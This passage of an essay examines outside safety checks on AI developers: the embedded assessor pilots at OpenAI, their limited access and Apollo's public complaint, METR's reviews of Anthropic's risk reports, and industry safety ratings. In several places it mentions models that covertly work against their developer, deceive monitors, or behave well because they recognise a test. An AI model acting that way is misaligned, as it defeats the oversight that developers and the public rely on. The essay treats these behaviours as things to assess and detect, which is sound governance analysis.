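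| Assessor | What it examines | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work covertly against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitors | The alignment work begins with a single run |
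| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Cannot publish results on models that only staff use |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team planned to test four claims: that training had not rewarded models for undermining their developer's controls, that demanding tests could not provoke such behaviour, that it had not occurred during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo intends to publish two reports.

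METR has more freedom within a narrower subject. It can set its own priorities for the training run, sample versions of the model from different stages, and read the records of OpenAI's monitors. It will look for failures those monitors missed, which is a good way to check a safety team's work because METR can compare what happened with what the team noticed.

Goodfire is the least independent. It will help OpenAI find and correct faults in training, and will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it still has some reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, since it might want such an offer again.

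The fullest account of an assessor's terms is Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce's staff have six weeks, from early December, to examine a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI's staff use. They can read the models' raw reasoning, selected unpublished tests, safety documents, and many records from earlier training and testing. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

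Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI. OpenAI provides the computing power, equipment and desks. It must also approve each team member, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Refusing payment removes the most obvious reason to please the company, but somebody else then has to fund the work, so a group with generous donors may be able to afford an assessment that a more suitable group cannot.

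OpenAI sees the report before publication and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Apollo has a similar arrangement, but OpenAI cannot request a cut just because a finding is unfavourable. Both groups can say publicly how any cuts affected their conclusions.

This right to describe the restrictions is valuable. Suppose an assessor finds that a monitor misses 30% of dangerous actions, and OpenAI removes the figure because it could help an attacker. The assessor can still write that the cut prevents readers from judging the report's main criticism, so readers know to ask about the monitor. But the right doesn't help much if a report contains dozens of cuts, most of them innocent.

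If Transluce objects to a cut or a refusal, it complains first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board. If that process fails, it can approach the committee directly. The committee will receive the complete findings, including those on internal models. These terms give the committee a source of information independent of the managers it supervises, which few company directors have. But the committee works in secret, so the public won't know whether it acted on the findings.

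### Employee-like access

The terms fall well short of what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None could read Slack, the messaging service where staff discuss their work.

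Apollo may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must tell OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. An engineer without that approval therefore can't tell an assessor about a cancelled test without OpenAI finding out, and few are likely to try after the dismissals of October 2026.

OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to meet other employees, that it has a procedure for confirming what they learn informally, and that no standard for embedded assessments exists yet. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at the company, said the groups were getting "deep access" to the tools and models that matter most for the claims in question. That may be true, since an assessor checking whether a monitor works mainly needs the monitor's records.

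The company also has reason to be careful, because an outsider with an employee's account could see designs worth billions to a rival, and every extra account gives hackers another way in. These risks are reasons to vet the assessors and monitor what they copy, but not to make employees get permission before speaking to them.

Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for doing all this voluntarily. He hopes the pilots will lead to the access that Altman promised. Transluce expects a broader assessment in early 2027.

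Anthropic made its pledge before OpenAI did, but it has also sought some control over what assessors say. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), which retells a Reuters investigation, reports that both companies sought restrictions on publication in negotiations that lasted until October. Anthropic acknowledged that it approves reports from new evaluators. OpenAI defended making cuts to protect confidential information.

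The right to approve a report gives a company more power than the right to cut parts of it, because withholding approval might prevent the whole report from appearing. If the company can only make cuts, some of the report still appears and readers can see that something was removed. Anthropic may need a right of approval while it gets to know an unfamiliar group, but that right is hard to reconcile with a promise to treat outsiders like employees of an independent inspector.

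### Apollo's complaint

The arrangement with Apollo ran into trouble within three weeks. In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the entire assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo had already said the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible assessment.

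Mark Chen, who runs research at OpenAI, called Meinke's statement a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He was also disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence a decision while talks continued, according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). Nightingale sided with Apollo, writing in a memo that the access was less than OpenAI had announced and too little to assess the four claims.

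Both accounts could be accurate, since Chen used the word "initial" and OpenAI may have meant to start with one part of training and add the rest later. But in its November announcement, OpenAI had promised Apollo selected public and unreleased models, training data, test results and records from its monitors for the first stage alone. If Meinke's description is accurate, OpenAI was offering much less. Apollo would also be unable to check OpenAI's claim about internal use, because a record of how a model was trained doesn't show what the model did afterwards.

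An invented example shows why scope matters. Suppose a developer's training work has 20 parts, and two of them reward a model for deceiving its monitors. An assessor who examines one part at random has a 10% chance of picking a faulty one. The chance of picking at least one faulty part rises to 28% with three parts and 76% with ten. If the developer chooses the part and already suspects where the faults are, the chance may be close to zero.

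A clean report on one part would therefore provide very little information about the other 19. It could do harm if the company advertised it as an independent assessment of its training. Apollo can limit that harm because it kept the right to explain its restrictions, and Meinke's complaint shows that it is willing to speak up before the final report.

Apollo has few other ways to put pressure on OpenAI. It can't fine the company or delay a launch. It could withdraw, but then nobody would check the claims, and OpenAI might prefer a more agreeable assessor next time. Faisal notes that OpenAI has argued against government-led oversight partly by saying that groups like Apollo can do the job. Each public quarrel with an assessor weakens that argument, which probably gives Apollo more influence than anything in its contract.

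### Reviews and ratings of what companies publish

Outsiders can also examine a developer's own account of its risks, as METR has done for several of Anthropic's reports. In March 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, though it disagreed with parts of the argument. One concern was that the model might have behaved well in Anthropic's alignment tests because it recognised them as tests, which would make the good results weaker evidence than Anthropic thought.

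A review like this can show that a company reached a reasonable conclusion for poor reasons. The same reasoning may lead to a wrong conclusion about the next, more capable model, especially now that Anthropic's most concrete tests no longer measure improvements.

METR's most influential review so far may be its 5 November assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. NPR reports that it raised fears about how close developers are to AI that builds its successors with little human help, and led to calls for new regulation. Anthropic's remaining duties to delay a model depend on this same question. An outside estimate makes it harder for the company to decide privately that it has not reached the threshold for those duties, even though METR cannot overrule it.

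Reviewers still depend on the company for most of their evidence. Although METR can find gaps in Anthropic's argument, it can't easily detect an undisclosed failed experiment.

Ratings cover more companies in less depth. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of experts grades developers on dozens of indicators. In December 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five companies got a D or D−. The governance section covers whether a company's legal structure protects its mission, how good and how public its whistleblowing policy is, and how it has treated staff who raised concerns. In framework scores published the same month, SaferAI assessed more directly who makes decisions and who can challenge them.

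Some of the evidence for such ratings comes from the companies themselves. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI lists the American and British AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs as outside testers. It says it gave assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates. The answer doesn't cover how long the testers had, what they wanted but couldn't get, or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

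A rating panel can give a company credit for a good whistleblowing policy but can't count the people who were too frightened to use the policy. Ratings are most useful for shaming companies that publish nothing, since that is easy to see from outside and easy to correct.

### Which failures each check can find

These checks differ most in their ability to find a false statement, a weak test or an overruled safety team.

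| Check | False statement | Weak test | Overruled team |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | Yes, if someone provides evidence | Rarely | Only through a whistleblower |
| European regulator | Yes, it can demand documents | Possibly, with expert help | Possibly, if it asks for the right records |
| Embedded assessor | Yes, within the agreed scope | Yes, this is its main strength | Only if staff can speak freely |
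| Review of a risk report | Sometimes | Yes, if the report describes the test fully | Rarely |
| Company rating | Rarely | Sometimes | No |

Outsiders can catch false statements most easily because they can compare them with records, but a company can usually overrule its safety team without making one. Suppose the staff who test a model for biological dangers ask for three weeks, leaders give them one, and the head of testing objects in writing. The company could still release the model with a system card that accurately lists every test.

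California's attorney general would have no case unless the company's framework had promised a minimum time for testing. The European Commission could demand the written objection only if it suspected that one existed. The four pilots at OpenAI would probably not cover the dispute, because they concern alignment and safeguards during training and internal use rather than biological tests. Even if an Apollo assessor heard about it from an approved employee, she could not publish it unless OpenAI confirmed it or she found independent proof. A ratings panel would see a thorough system card and might raise the company's grade.

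California's whistleblower protection might not cover the head of testing either, because a shortened test is rarely enough to show a danger of catastrophe. The staff wanted the other two weeks to determine whether such a danger existed.

OpenAI could make such disputes visible without revealing anything about its models' designs. It could give assessors every Safety Advisory Group recommendation and the leaders' decision on it, and let any employee speak to them privately. An assessor could then publish how many recommendations the leaders rejected in a year, and the Safety and Security Committee could read the reasons for each rejection.
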